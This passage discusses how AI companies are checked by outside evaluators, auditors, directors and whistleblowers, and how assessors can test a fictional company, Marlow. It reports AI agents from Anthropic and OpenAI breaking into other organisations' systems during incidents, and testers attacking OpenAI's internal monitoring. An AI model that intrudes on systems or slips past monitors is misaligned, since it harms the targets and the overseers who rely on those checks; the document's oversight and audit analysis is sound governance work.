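Gyges is right that METR can't force Anthropic to do anything, but he goes too far in concluding that it is no meaningful check. A request from METR has already led Anthropic to find a serious incident it had missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which Claude broke into other organisations' systems. While gathering the transcripts METR had requested, Anthropic noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

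### The limited inquiry at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research had far less time at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. Jackson and Ford report that the two organisations could study the period from 26 June to 13 July, while Forlini gives 7 to 13 July. METR described the roughly 1,300 transcripts it received as "focused on" the shorter period, which may explain the difference.

The investigators never had access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. They received much more complete data only near the end, and it greatly changed their understanding of events. They also had to analyse much of the material with an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. They could still reconstruct how the agents worked together.

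Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, notes that METR worried that companies might not invite investigators again. METR acknowledged that this influenced its drafting and handling of redactions, although it stands by its main conclusions. Singh argues that evaluators need time to verify evidence, permission to examine the company's decisions, and access that the company can't end because of an unwelcome finding.

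Outside testers can be more productive when they have a narrow task. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found several new weaknesses. This kind of test shows whether a safeguard can fail, but not whether anyone would act when it raises an alarm.

### Auditors, directors and whistleblowers

Some people who check a company from the inside depend less on its managers. An internal auditor can read everything and stay for years, but usually can't publish their findings. The auditor's independence depends on who can dismiss them. Marlow's auditor used to report to the head of finance, who also sets the infrastructure team's budget, but now reports to a board committee that alone decides the auditor's pay and dismissal.

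Directors have the authority to overrule the chief executive but often know only what the chief executive tells them. Marlow's committee therefore meets the auditor and the deputy head of safety four times a year, for about two hours each time, without other managers present. The deputy head can mention a problem at these meetings without requesting a special one, which colleagues would notice. The committee also gets the list of vetoes, overruled vetoes and late approvals directly from the company's records.

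Whistleblowing is a last resort for when these channels fail. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors at least once a quarter. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, so an infrastructure engineer who notices a missing filter may not qualify.

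Contracts can also stop people from speaking out. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An assessor should ask to see the agreements that departing employees sign, because former employees can speak about a company more freely than current ones.

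Marlow extends its own protection to contractors and to reports of any serious harm. This will bring in some complaints about pay or personal disputes, and the auditor expects to spend about a day a month sorting them. An external lawyer receives reports about the auditor or the chief executive.

### How to judge a company

Published documents are a poor basis for judging how a company works. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reports that the nonprofit SaferAI scored companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Google DeepMind objected that the scores left out some of its safety work. A company could also score well for procedures that its staff ignore.

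Assessors who visit the company should agree on the terms with it beforehand. Marlow's assessors may publish their findings, and Marlow has five working days to request redactions of customer data, trade secrets or unfixed security holes. The assessors may say where they removed something and whether they thought the removal was justified. The visit takes two assessors two weeks and requires about 50 hours of Marlow's staff time.

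The assessors ask for these documents:

- the list of risk owners, as it stands now and as it stood a year ago
- the launch rules, with every exception and approval from the past year
- the complete log of warnings
- bonus formulas and the last five promotion cases in each team
- the computing power and staff that safety teams requested, received and used
- the agreements that departing employees sign.

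The assessors need complete lists because they have to choose the sample themselves. Marlow's log has 200 entries. If staff mishandled 20 of them and the assessors read 30 at random, they have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one mishandled entry, but they might see none if Marlow chose the 30.

The assessors then interview ten people separately, including a product manager, an evaluator, an on-call engineer, a contractor and someone who left recently. They choose whom to interview, and no manager or company lawyer sits in. Everyone answers the same questions: who could have stopped the last launch, what happened to the last warning they gave, and what they would lose by giving another. At Marlow, a written rule gives the interpreter a veto. The evaluators know this, but two product managers think the head of product still decides.

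The interviews also provide an estimate of how many warnings never reached the log. The ten people remember 25 warnings from the past year, and 20 of them are in the log. If that share is typical, the 200 logged warnings are 80% of a total of about 250, and about 50 are missing. The number missing is probably higher, because people tend to remember the dramatic warnings, which are also the most likely to be logged.

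Finally, the assessors compare records that different teams keep. Marlow released 12 updates, and written warnings delayed four of them. The interpreter cleared two and vetoed two, and the chief executive overruled one veto. The letter giving reasons is dated the day before launch, but the board member's copy arrived three days after launch. The assessors can't tell whether the chief executive weighed the risk before launch and wrote it down later, or never weighed it.

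Response times depend on which event they are measured from. In ten cases of a missing safeguard, Marlow's log shows a median of 50 minutes from the first report to action. The assessors search the engineers' chat messages and find that in three of these cases someone had mentioned the fault before it was reported, in one case nine days before. The people who respond to reports are quick, so Marlow should work on getting staff to file them.

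Most of these signs can be faked, some more easily than others:

| Sign | How a company can fake it | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Every risk has an owner | Fill in the list before the visit | Last year's list, and answers from three teams |
| Staff pass a drill | Tell them when it will happen | A drill at an hour the assessors choose |
| Managers rarely overrule warnings | Discourage people from writing them down | Warnings that staff remember |
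| Safety concerns delay launches | Blame safety for a delay with another cause | The work that staff did during the delay |
| Staff respond quickly | Start the clock at the formal report | Earlier chat messages and customer complaints |
| Safety has a large budget | Charge ordinary costs to it | Records of what the machines ran |

Decisions that require a real sacrifice, such as giving up a month of sales, cancelling an executive's bonus or publishing an embarrassing finding, are harder to fake. Even these can mislead if they all date from the weeks after a scandal, so the assessors look for at least one from a quiet period.

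After reading the draft, Marlow's chief executive asks the assessors to remove the paragraph about the late letter. They leave it in because it reveals no customer data, trade secrets or security holes.
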